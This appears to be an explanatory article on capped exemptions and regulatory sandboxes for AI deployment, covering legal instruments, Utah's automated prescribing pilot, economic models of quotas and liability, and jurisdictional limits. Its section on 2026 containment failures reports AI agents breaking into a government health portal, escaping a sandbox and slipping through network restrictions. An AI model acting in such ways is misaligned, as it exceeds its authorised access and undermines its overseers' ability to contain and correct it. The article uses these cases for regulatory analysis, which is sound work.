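# Scale-Capped Exemptions and Sandboxes for Experimental AI Deployment

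## What a capped exemption is

In October 2025, Utah agreed to let the company Doctronic use an AI system to renew prescriptions, a task state law reserves for licensed clinicians. A physician would check each renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached a pharmacy. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) also set a twelve-month term, limited the system to a list of common drugs, and required the company to report its results monthly.

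An arrangement like this is a capped exemption, which is permission to depart from a rule, granted on conditions and limited in size, scope and time. Governments have used such exemptions for financial products, vehicles, medical devices and legal services, and more recently for AI. The rule stays in force for everyone else, and the recipient must still obey every law that the exemption does not name. The caps vary considerably. In Utah, the drug list and the end date limited the exemption. The figure of 250 was the point at which physicians could stop checking renewals in advance, and there was no cap on how many patients the company could serve.

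Regulators use capped exemptions to try to learn how a new use of a technology works in practice while it is still small enough to stop. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic account of why this is difficult in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody yet knows what needs changing. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, and stopping it may be hard. Under a ban, the regulator learns nothing about the new use, while full approval exposes the whole population at once to any harm it causes.

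AI makes it harder to know before deployment how a product will perform. According to *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*, a think-tank paper from the Future of Privacy Forum, this is because a generative model can give different answers to the same input, conditions in the field may not match the training data, and a model that passes its developer's tests may still do badly outside them. Doctronic's evidence had this sort of gap. In a company study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, its system's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. But urgent-care visits differ from prescription renewals, and no such study could show how patients would answer an automated questionnaire about a drug they had taken for years. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) attributes to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the similar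 view that live testing reveals things consultation cannot easily uncover when the law is uncertain and the innovation is promising.

### The legal forms

An exemption can take several legal forms, and they differ mostly in how far the recipient can rely on them.

A **no-action letter** is a statement by agency staff that they will not recommend enforcement if the recipient keeps to stated conditions. eCFR's *Requests for exemptive, no-action and interpretative letters* sets out the rules for such letters at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator. A no-action letter binds only the division that issued it, so the commissioners remain free to act, and only the named beneficiary may rely on it. The same rules provide for an exemptive letter, which binds the Commission itself. Staff can issue one only where the Commission has the power to exempt and has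 delegated it to them. A no-action letter needs no such power, so it is easier to issue but gives the recipient less protection. In 2022, for example, CFTC staff withdrew the letter they had given the prediction market PredictIt.

**Enforcement discretion** is an agency's choice not to enforce a rule that still stands. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses it in a pilot called TEMPO. Under the Federal Register notice (2025), makers of certain digital health devices that lack authorisation for a given use may ask the FDA not to enforce some requirements, such as premarket authorisation, when they supply the device within a linked federal payment scheme. In return, manufacturers collect and share data on how the devices perform. *Staying on TEMPO*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reports that the FDA expects to admit up to about ten US manufacturers in each clinical area. This caps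 the number of companies but does not by itself limit how many patients use the devices.

Discretion can also be far less formal. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Utah waived its own requirements for an automated prescribing pilot under a signed contract, while the FDA only signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

A **waiver** sets a requirement aside for a named party in advance. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, uses the word only where Congress expressly gave the power to waive, and uses "exemption" where the power is implied. Agencies do not follow this distinction, and "exemption" here covers both. In *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), ACUS urges agencies to announce how long each waiver lasts, treat similar applicants alike and explain their decisions in writing.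 Repeated, similar waivers are some evidence that a rule fits badly, and ACUS recommends that an agency that keeps granting them consider rewriting the rule.

In a **statutory exemption with a numerical limit**, the law itself sets the cap. US vehicle law, for instance, has long let the transport department exempt a manufacturer from safety standards, on certain grounds, for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Because an agency cannot change such a cap on its own, the cap is firm but slow to correct if the legislature chose badly.

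Utah's **mitigation agreement** is a contract that permits a company to deploy AI despite a particular rule. Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024, amended in 2026) lets the state's AI office and the agency responsible for the rule grant that permission. The contract may lower civil fines or give the company time to fix a breach before any penalty. It must specify limits on use, which may include the number of users and where they live. The applicant must show that the scale, scope and duration of the test fit its risks. In the Doctronic agreement, the state's licensing division promised to forgo certain enforcement over the AI system's renewals and against the clinicians who let their names be used for them, as long as the company kept to the terms.

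A **regulatory sandbox** is a programme in which a regulator supervises live tests of new products, sometimes under relaxed rules. The regulator may use any of the other instruments within a sandbox, or none, so a sandbox does not in itself provide relief from rules.

| Form | Who grants it | Does it bind the agency? | Does it bind private claimants? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-action letter | Agency staff | Only the issuing division, under CFTC rules | No | On its expiry date, or when staff withdraw it |
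| Enforcement discretion | The agency that enforces the rule | Usually not | No | When the agency resumes enforcement |
| Waiver | An agency with legal power to waive | Yes, on the waiver's terms | Depends on the statute | On its end date, or by revocation |
| Statutory exemption with a numerical limit | The legislature, often through an agency | Yes | Depends on the statute | At the cap or end date, or when the law changes |
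| Sandbox | The regulator that runs it | Depends on the relief inside it | Usually not | At the end of the test, or earlier if the regulator stops it |
| Mitigation agreement | Utah's AI office and the responsible agency | The signing agency, while the agreement lasts | No | After 12 months, with up to two 12-month extensions, or at any time if the office ends it |

The column on private claimants matters because a company with an exemption from a public regulator usually remains open to lawsuits from the people it harms. In Utah, the agreement leaves patients' legal remedies untouched, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that companies must insure themselves against claims or show that they can pay them. Participants in sandboxes under the European Union's AI Act also stay liable for damage to third parties. The Regulatory Review's *Will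 AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* records the complaint that this liability will deter developers from joining.

It may well deter some, especially small firms. But a failed test can harm people, and often those exposed to it never chose to take part. Kwon (2026), a South Korean patent attorney, makes this point in the column *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야* ("AI should advance towards innovation while verifying safety"). Kwon describes three Korean trials involving people who had not applied to any sandbox: patients filmed in trauma rooms, pedestrians filmed by delivery robots, and callers whose voices were checked for signs of fraud by a phone service.

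### Three things called a sandbox

Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, defines a regulatory sandbox as a supervised space where companies can test innovative products in real-world conditions before putting them on the market. This definition does not include relief from any rule, and many sandboxes offer none. Sandboxes can provide advice from a regulator, an environment for testing, or relief from rules, but only relief is an exemption.

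France's data protection authority, the CNIL, runs an advisory sandbox. In 2024 it worked with France Travail, the public employment service, on a generative AI tool for jobseekers, and afterwards recommended filters for sensitive terms and standard prompts that steer users away from entering personal data. It did not waive any legal duties, because EU data protection law does not allow it to. For this reason, the CNIL calls its programme a "sandbox" rather than a "regulatory sandbox".

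Utah's statute separates advice from relief by giving each its own contract. The mitigation agreement provides relief, while the joint interpretation agreement clarifies how a law applies to an AI product without relaxing it. The CFTC makes a comparable distinction: people other than the recipient may rely on an interpretative letter, but a no-action letter protects only its beneficiary. This makes sense because a correct reading of the law applies to everyone, while relief is granted to a particular company.

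Singapore's Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox is a good example of a test environment. It brings together model developers, companies that deploy the models and outside testers, who assess products against a shared catalogue of tests. Buscemi and colleagues call such facilities technical sandboxes and distinguish them from the EU AI Act's regulatory sandboxes, in which a public authority takes part. A company that runs every test in a technical sandbox could still have to comply with every rule.

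In the AI Act's sandboxes, authorities give guidance and supervise testing. They may not impose administrative fines on a participant that follows the agreed plan and their guidance in good faith, but the rules still apply. The value of this protection is uncertain because the Act's fines mostly concern systems already on the market or in service, and sandbox testing comes earlier. Buscemi and colleagues read the Act as also allowing temporary departures from duties such as documentation and logging, though the Act does not explicitly grant a general power to exempt.

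### From financial technology to AI

Regulators used this approach before it was called a sandbox. In 2004 the central bank of the Philippines let two telecoms companies pilot mobile money under relaxed rules, and guidelines on electronic money followed five years later. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, opened the first regulatory sandbox for financial technology to applicants in May 2016, according to *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandboxes* (Nabil, 2024). Other countries quickly copied it, and by November 2020 the World Bank had counted 73 sandboxes, open or announced, in 57 jurisdictions. The Regulatory Review notes that supporters cite a study in which firms in the UK programme raised more capital than comparable firms outside it.

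Sandboxes did less well in the United States. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau set up two sandbox programmes in 2019, then let one of them lapse in September 2022 together with its no-action letters. At least eleven states opened their own, but many struggled to attract applicants. Nabil thinks the most notable American sandbox was outside finance. In August 2020, Utah's Supreme Court began letting firms not owned by lawyers provide some legal services, and the programme admitted more than 30 organisations. He also warns against reading much into the number of sandboxes, since a country can have many that attract no participants and change no rules.

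By then interest was moving to AI. In 2024 the EU adopted its AI Act, which requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox. That same year, Utah created the office that later signed the Doctronic agreement. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a 2025 count of 31 national sandboxes focused on AI, including advisory ones. In May 2026, when only one of the 27 EU member states had a working AI sandbox, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone the deadline for setting them up from August 2026 to August 2027. According to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026), member states agreed on common principles for sandboxes in general on 4 December 2026. Such sandboxes may include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements.

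The proposed SANDBOX Act would let companies seek waivers from federal rules for AI products, and the argument in Washington is over whether such exemptions would stay small. *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, from the Center for American Progress, attacks the bill as a route to broad federal deregulation in the name of innovation. Caps are meant to prevent that outcome, because an exemption without limits and a duty to produce evidence deregulates whoever obtains it.

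### Two questions for every case

A capped exemption succeeds only if its limits keep harm small and it yields usable evidence. Good results on one test can make it easy to miss bad results on the other. A pilot with a handful of users may hurt nobody but produce no useful evidence. A large pilot may allow injuries it should have prevented, even though it produces excellent data about them.

Evidence is "usable" if it helps somebody decide what to do with the rule. Utah's AI office signs agreements mainly so that pilots can help show whether a rule needs updating and what the new version should contain. Kwon applies the same standard to Korea, giving less weight to the number of approvals than to whether trial data are used to change the law. In August 2026 the Korean parliament passed an amendment to the privacy statute that will let developers use some personal data for AI under strengthened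 safeguards. The amendment takes effect six months after promulgation, and until then some services that need original voice and video recordings can test with them only inside a sandbox.

Early results from Utah show how the two answers can differ. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports that after about three months of live operation, officials had heard of no serious safety incident from the company or the public. They did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, because most outcome measures belonged to later phases. Licensed practitioners were still authorising every request, so the absence of reported incidents gave the state little evidence of how the system would perform without their approval.

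## Deciding whether a capped exemption suits the risk

An official who receives a request for a capped exemption first has to decide whether a cap would contain the harm. For many products it would. If an AI system gives bad advice to one customer in a thousand, limiting the number of customers also limits the number of bad outcomes. But with some AI systems, including the most capable ones, the damage depends little on the number of customers.

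### When a cap contains harm

The expected harm from an activity is the product of three quantities:

expected harm = number of uses × chance of harm per use × severity of the harm

Suppose a hypothetical automated prescribing system makes a harmful error in one of every 2,000 renewals, and each error causes the patient harm equivalent to $20,000. The expected harm is $10,000 over 1,000 renewals (half an error) and $10 million over a million renewals (500 errors).

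A regulator rarely knows the chance of harm in advance, but a cap lets it calculate the maximum loss if it also has an upper limit on the loss from each failure. If all 1,000 renewals went wrong at $20,000 each, the total loss would be $20 million.

A capped exemption works only if the cap limits the thing that causes harm. TEMPO's cap on manufacturers does not do this, and neither does the US cap on exempt vehicles, which doesn't limit how far each one drives. Similarly, a cap on users doesn't limit the number of uses unless the regulator also limits how often each person can use the product.

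### Where a cap on users fails

**Harm to outsiders.** A cap on participants does not limit how many other people each participant can affect. Korean delivery robots, for example, film pedestrians. Similarly, if a regulator lets 100 companies make sales calls with an AI system and each company calls 10,000 people a day, the pilot reaches a million people a day. The regulator can often fix this by capping calls or miles driven instead of participants.

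Some harms cause further harms. A faulty trading program can force other firms to sell at a loss, and malicious software can copy itself to new machines. If each harm causes R further harms on average, and R is below 1, the total is the original harm divided by (1 − R). That is twice the original harm at R = 0.5 and ten times at R = 0.9. If R is 1 or above, the harm keeps spreading until something outside the pilot stops it, so capping the number of starting points gives little protection.

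**Correlated failure.** An AI company's customers usually share one model, so a single flaw can reach all of them on the same day. If a pilot has 10,000 users and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being harmed, the expected number harmed is ten. If the failures are independent, the actual number will almost certainly be between one and 20. If they all come from one shared flaw, there is a 999-in-1,000 chance that nobody is harmed and a 1-in-1,000 chance that all 10,000 users are. The cap still limits how many people can be harmed, but the regulator has to be willing to accept harm to every user in the pilot at once. An uneventful pilot is also much weaker evidence of safety when failures share a cause, because a pilot with this level of risk would be uneventful 999 times out of 1,000.

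**Severe harm from a single use.** If one person could use a model to build a dangerous weapon or break into a hospital network, the expected harm is large even when a cap keeps the number of uses small. In its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches the higher "Critical" threshold is dangerous before it has any customers, so OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans".

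A cap also stops working once the developer gives up control of the product. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights can keep running the model even after a regulator withdraws the exemption.

### The containment failures of 2026

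In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had assigned the agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another government health body. It then hacked into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records or personal information. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems were potentially compromised.

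A cap on users would not have prevented this breach, because OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and the agent had no outside users. What mattered was how many times OpenAI ran its agents. The company found the breach through a retrospective review of what it described as billions of evaluation and training runs. At that volume, something that happens once in a billion runs is likely to happen. A regulator could cap runs instead of users, but training a model takes a great many runs, and a cap low enough to rule out rare events would probably rule out training too. Cutting the agent off from other people's computers would have prevented this breach.

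The delay in finding out was just as serious, because the power to end an exemption at any time is of little use if the regulator learns of an incident three months late. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company emailed the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff there first noticed the message the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email.

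Two pauses in OpenAI's training followed other incidents. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* in August that the company had paused training of its most capable models after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, here an isolated computing environment with no regulator involved. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also held back its largest planned run while it trained and tested at a smaller scale, a sort of cap on the size of the training run.

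The second pause began after an incident on 20 September. An agent in training was supposed to search an offline copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. The pause ended on 1 October. Again, there were no customers, so a cap would have had nothing to limit. OpenAI instead addressed the cause by deciding that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

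A closed test can fail to contain a model even when an outside specialist runs it. In August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked a third party's system. According to the Office of Representative Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), the model reached the internet because an independent testing company had misconfigured its setup. A regulator who calls for a closed test instead of granting an exemption still has to ask how the developer knows the test is closed.

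One answer is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the September incident, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an aspiration and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous for AI as in older industries. The September incident supports that doubt. OpenAI already had a safety case for the run, but it wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. The document was still useful, because when the assumption proved false, the company knew which argument had failed and stopped the other runs that depended on it.

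OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides the company's controls into three stages. OpenAI isolates models during research, tests and closely monitors them during internal use, and protects against misuse and misbehaviour at scale when it releases them externally. A cap on customers could only matter at external release, and all the failures described above happened earlier.

### Limited releases of frontier models

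Developers sometimes release a new frontier model to selected users first. This looks like a capped exemption, since a few people try something that may later reach the whole public. In 2026 OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 in this way at the US government's request. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) discusses that release as part of what he calls a de facto licensing system.

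The system grew out of an executive order in June, which called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls (limits on what companies may supply to foreigners) to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Conner notes that the administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

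A limited release like this is the opposite of an exemption. No rule forbade the general release of GPT-5.6, so the government's request added a restriction instead of lifting one. The public also didn't get what should come with an exemption, such as published conditions, an end date and a duty to produce evidence about a rule.

Lawyers disagreed about how serious this was. J. Benton Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objected that the order relied on broad executive discretion and tried to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order contained the basis of a workable system but was wrong to leave that system voluntary. Some in the industry also wanted more formal rules. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) describes companies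 that had welcomed a hands-off approach but now missed the style of regulation under President Biden.

Limited release reduces harm mainly through the choice of users. Suppose one person in 10,000 would try to use a model for a serious crime. A public release to a million people would reach 100 of them. A release to 200 people picked at random would have about a 2% chance of reaching one, and vetting the 200 should lower that chance further. This protection against misuse can last as long as the developer keeps the weights private and can close accounts. Limited release protects much less against a model that misbehaves by itself, because a trustworthy user may not notice what an agent is doing, and the agents in the 2026 incidents had no outside users.

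### Why a quota can beat a tax

A regulator can use the harm formula to determine whether a cap would work, but not whether a cap is better than the alternatives, such as taxing the activity, making the developer pay for damage, or waiting. Economists have built several models of this choice and reached different answers, largely because they make different assumptions about who learns and how.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) comes closest to describing a capped exemption. In its model, a developer and a regulator begin with the same estimate of the chance that a technology is beneficial. The developer then decides how far to take it, which can mean the amount of research, the computing power used in training or the number of people using a product. The developer cannot undo what it has done. Given the same beliefs, it always wants to go at least as far as the regulator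 does, perhaps because other people bear part of the harm.

As the technology advances, the developer learns whether it is safe. The regulator does not see what the developer learns, and does not know how fast the developer will learn or whether it will learn anything. The regulator can set a charge that depends on how far the developer takes the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the schedule of charges that leaves the regulator best off when the developer's learning follows the worst possible path.

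The answer is a fixed fee for taking part, no further charge up to a certain level, and a hard quota at that level. Write U(l) for the developer's expected payoff at level l and V(l) for the regulator's, both calculated from their shared starting estimate. The quota L* is the level that maximises

[U(l) − U(0)] + V(l)

and the fee is U(L*) − U(0), the whole of what the developer would expect to gain if it learned nothing on the way.

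The developer might learn nothing, and in that case no scheme can give the regulator more than the maximum of the expression above. That maximum is therefore the most any scheme can guarantee. The fee and quota deliver exactly this amount when the developer learns nothing, and learning never makes the regulator worse off on average. If the developer gets bad news and stops early, the regulator is glad, because it is the more cautious of the two and would also have wanted to stop. Otherwise the developer stops at the quota, as it would have without learning.

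For the same reason, there is no charge per unit before the quota is reached. Such a charge could make a developer stop when both sides would gain from continuing. Without it, the developer stops early only when it has lost confidence in the technology.

A tax fails because the regulator cannot see how confident the developer is. In a simplified version of one of Koh and Sanguanmoo's examples, with invented numbers, a good technology earns the developer 1 for each unit of development, and a bad one loses it 1. The public gains or loses the same amounts, except that a bad technology does extra harm equal to 0.01 times the square of the number of units developed. A developer who is 51% sure the technology is good expects to profit from every further unit, so it never chooses to stop. At 1,000 units, the public's expected loss is 4,880.

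With a tax of 0.2 per unit, this developer stops, but one who is 61% sure carries on. At level 1,000, the public's expected loss is still 3,480 after counting the tax revenue. Raising the tax only raises the confidence a developer needs to carry on. At a tax of 1 per unit, a developer would stop unless it were certain, so most good technologies would be stopped too. A quota of 10 units with no tax would hold the expected loss at 51% confidence to 0.29.

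The danger is greatest with technologies that fail rarely but badly. Each month without a disaster makes the developer a little more confident, and Koh and Sanguanmoo show that in the worst case its confidence grows just fast enough for it to continue despite the tax. In this situation, which they call weak optimism, the developer is hopeful enough to continue, but the regulator would stop given the same information. Market crashes and engineered pandemics fit the pattern, and an AI agent that behaves well over millions of runs and then breaks into a government website might fit it too.

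A tax that rises steeply enough with scale can also protect the public, and a hard quota is the extreme case of such a tax. The drawback is that a quota also stops developers who have learned that their system is very promising. The regulator would like to let them continue, but it can't reliably distinguish them from developers who are only mildly optimistic, since both would ask to expand.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's remedy is to adjust the quota as the regulator learns. In this version of the model, the regulator should adjust the quota only in response to changes in its own beliefs. A regulator without the expertise to form its own view therefore has no good reason to change the quota.

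The fee also affects how high the quota should be. The regulator in the model can accept a higher quota than it prefers because it collects the developer's expected gain through the fee. If a real exemption charges no fee, or if the money cannot make up for the harm, then by the same reasoning the quota should be lower, close to the regulator's own preference.

### Testing, liability and delay

Making developers liable for the harm they cause seems simpler than a quota, but a company cannot pay more than it has. A firm worth $10 million that risks causing $1 billion of damage stands to lose only $10 million. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) examines this problem when the harm an algorithm might do to others is very uncertain. It finds that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing is enough by itself. When tests are cheap, however, combining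 mandatory tests with liability comes close to the best outcome for society, even if developers cannot pay for all the damage. *The Dos and Don'ts of Regulating AI*, Kellogg Insight's plain-language account of the research, says that a ban on risky applications is also unlikely to work well by itself.

Testing can reveal a dangerous product before it reaches the public, which matters most when the damage would be too large for the firm to cover. Liability gives the firm a reason to care about the test result, and to hold back a product that passed but still worries its engineers. Utah's agreements combine similar measures, since they require monitoring and leave patients free to sue.

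Guerreiro and his colleagues later changed the model and its main result. In the current version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) assume that developers and regulators may disagree about the risks, that the regulator cannot observe what developers expect, and that a trial release can reduce the uncertainty. A Pigouvian tax, which charges a producer for the harm it does to others, fails to produce the best outcome in this model because of the disagreement and the hidden expectations. For instance, a developer convinced that its product is harmless expects to pay almost nothing under the tax and will release it. Guerreiro and his colleagues propose that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a sandbox, and after a sandbox use the evidence to choose between public release and withdrawal. This policy achieves the best outcome for society in their model.

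Guerreiro and colleagues, like Koh and Sanguanmoo, favour a limited experiment over a tax because the regulator cannot see what the developer believes. But Guerreiro and colleagues' second step depends on being able to withdraw the product, while Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that development is irreversible. Each assumption fits some products. A state can switch off an automated prescribing service and send patients back to their doctors, but it cannot recall model weights once they are published. When a deployment is harder to reverse, the regulator should worry more about the first user and rely less on its power to end the pilot.

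Koh and Sanguanmoo also considered whether liability could replace their quota. They found that when a developer can pay only a limited amount, payments tied to the eventual harm reduce the problem but don't remove it. Liability can also discourage innovation. Gans (2024), an economist who has studied how fast society should adopt AI, cites research in which patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability law.

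The remaining alternative is to wait. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that can raise productivity in many sectors but might also cause harm, with society learning about the risk over time. In the model, the best path is gradual and typically convex, so adoption starts slowly and speeds up later. Early adoption exposes people to the technology when society knows least about it, while a short delay sacrifices only the output the technology would have added in the meantime.

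Acemoglu and Lensman also find, in a result they call paradoxical, that faster growth in a technology's productivity calls for slower adoption if the potential damage is large and proportional to that productivity. Fast growth makes the future stakes large compared with current gains, so it is worth more to learn before committing. Their working paper (Acemoglu and Lensman 2023) stated the result for proportional damage in general, and the published paper added the condition that the damage be large.

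*Regulating Transformative Technologies* presents a model in which unregulated firms adopt a technology inefficiently because they do not bear all of the damage it causes. In that model, a single rule for all sectors helps but generally does not fix the problem. This supports judging exemptions product by product, since the same AI system might be safe enough for drafting letters but too risky for controlling a power station.

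How far this argument for delay applies to a capped exemption depends on how society learns about the technology. As Koh and Sanguanmoo point out, learning in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is public and does not depend on anyone's decisions, so society learns simply by waiting. Gans changed this assumption so that society learns about a technology only if somebody adopts it. In that case, a ban prevents learning, and a small deployment is valuable for what it teaches as well as for its direct benefits.

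Real cases lie between the two. A state considering AI prescribing could wait for Utah's results and lose little. Utah could not wait for another state's results, because no other state was as far along. Before exposing its own residents to a trial, an agency should therefore find out whether someone else is about to produce the evidence.

### What the models leave out

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator sets the quota and the developer obeys it, but real companies also lobby. A firm that has spent two years building a business under a quota has customers and investors who want the quota raised, and their pressure looks much the same whether the product is good or bad. Tying the quota to the regulator's beliefs gives only limited protection, because the firm often supplies the evidence for those beliefs and can decide which results to present first and which incidents to call minor.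 A regulator that might give in to this pressure has a reason to start with a smaller pilot, or to write the conditions for expansion before the company has customers to mobilise.

The model also has only one developer. With several, each may stay within its own quota while the total grows, and if they all build on the same underlying AI model, their failures may be correlated. The regulator in the model can see exactly how far development has gone. That assumption is generous, since OpenAI itself took weeks to find out what its agent had done in the Medicare breach.

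The case for quotas over taxes holds despite these gaps, since lobbyists can also push for a lower tax and a tax also needs something to measure. But a quota works only as well as the agency enforces it.

### An order for the decision

An official choosing between an exemption, a closed test and a refusal can work through the following questions in order. The list starts with problems that a smaller cap cannot fix.

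1. **Could a single use, or a single test run, cause harm that nobody could accept?** If so, no number of users is small enough for an exemption. The official should allow at most a closed test, after the developer has shown how it will contain the system and someone independent has checked. If the developer cannot show this, the official should refuse.

2. **Can the regulator count the thing that causes harm?** If outsiders are at risk, the cap should count calls, miles or transactions instead of customers. If each harm tends to cause at least one more, the product belongs in a closed test.

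3. **Can somebody stop the deployment, and would the regulator hear of trouble soon enough to do it?** An exemption makes little sense for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish. For a hosted service, the official should ask how the developer would detect an incident and how many hours it would take to report it.

4. **Could a closed test, or another government's pilot, answer the question?** If it could, that should come first, since it exposes fewer people. Some questions, such as how patients respond to an automated questionnaire, need a live trial.

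5. **Could the regulator accept the harm if the system failed every participant at once?** If it could not, the cap is too high, however low the expected harm. The developer should also be able to pay for a failure of that size or have insurance that would. If no cap is both low enough to pass this test and large enough to produce evidence, the official should refuse.

6. **Does the agency have the staff to judge the evidence for itself and to refuse a request for more room?** An agency that depends on the company's own account of its results cannot safely move a quota in either direction. It should get outside help before it grants the exemption, or wait until it has hired people who can do the work.

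## Finding the legal power and choosing which rule to relax

An official who wants to allow a small trial needs the legal power to do so, which depends on who made the rule. A legislature can change its own statutes. An agency can rewrite its own regulations by following the required procedure, and can make exceptions to them where the law permits, but it can set aside a statute only if the legislature has given it that power. Utah's Supreme Court could relax the rules on who may provide legal services because the state constitution makes the court responsible for regulating lawyers.

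The official also has to find out who can enforce the rule, since there is often more than one enforcer. An agency may impose fines, a prosecutor may bring criminal charges, and an injured customer may sue. If one of them promises not to enforce the rule, that promise usually does not bind the others.

### Agency penalties and private lawsuits

American agencies have wide freedom to leave a rule unenforced. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the FDA to step in because it had never approved the drugs for that purpose. The agency refused, and the US Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review such a refusal. The Court left open whether courts could review a policy of non-enforcement so extreme that the agency had in effect abandoned its duties. Leaving one small pilot alone is far from such a policy, though promising a whole industry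 the same treatment comes closer.

Such a promise is weak because the conduct stays unlawful. Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, people can sue for $500 for each call that uses an artificial voice without the required consent. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, confirmed in 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Suppose FCC staff promised not to pursue a company that tested an AI sales agent by calling 10,000 people once each without their consent. The company could still owe those people $5 million, and a court could triple the sum if the violation was wilful.

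Congress has also given the FCC power to exempt certain kinds of calls from the consent rule. A person who answers a call that meets the terms of an exemption has no claim under that rule. The FCC's interpretation of the statute offers less certainty, because the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) that federal trial courts hearing these lawsuits do not have to accept it.

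A company that is fully exempt from a rule can usually still be liable for negligence. A patient harmed by an automated prescribing system, for example, could argue that the company was negligent even if the state had waived the requirement for a licensed clinician. Leaving such claims in place gives people a remedy if the regulator has misjudged the risk. An official should therefore check for private rights to sue before offering relief, and tell the company clearly which ones remain.

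### Why a state cannot waive federal law

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law. A state can drop its own penalties and decline to help federal officials, but it cannot permit anyone to break a federal rule.

Cannabis is the best-known example. In 2002, county deputies and federal agents visited Diane Monson, a Californian who grew six cannabis plants for medical use. The deputies concluded that she was obeying state law. The federal agents seized and destroyed the plants anyway, and in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could ban growing cannabis for medical use even though California allowed it.

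A state exemption similarly does not free an AI company from federal requirements. If the company's product counts as a medical device under federal law, a promise from a state licensing board does not bind the FDA. Federal privacy law also still applies. The company therefore needs either separate federal relief or a product that already complies with federal rules.

Likewise, a federal waiver removes only a federal requirement. A state can still enforce its own law on the same subject unless Congress has overridden it, so a company might hold a federal waiver and still be unable to operate in half the country.

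### The EU AI Act, step by step

EU member states are in much the same position as American states. The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. A national authority therefore cannot exempt a company from it unless the Act allows it to.

The Act's heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or help decide who gets a public benefit. Before selling one or putting it into use, the developer must manage its risks, document how it works, provide for human oversight and show that it meets the Act's requirements. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary of this year's amendments, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields of use and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products such as medical devices and lifts.

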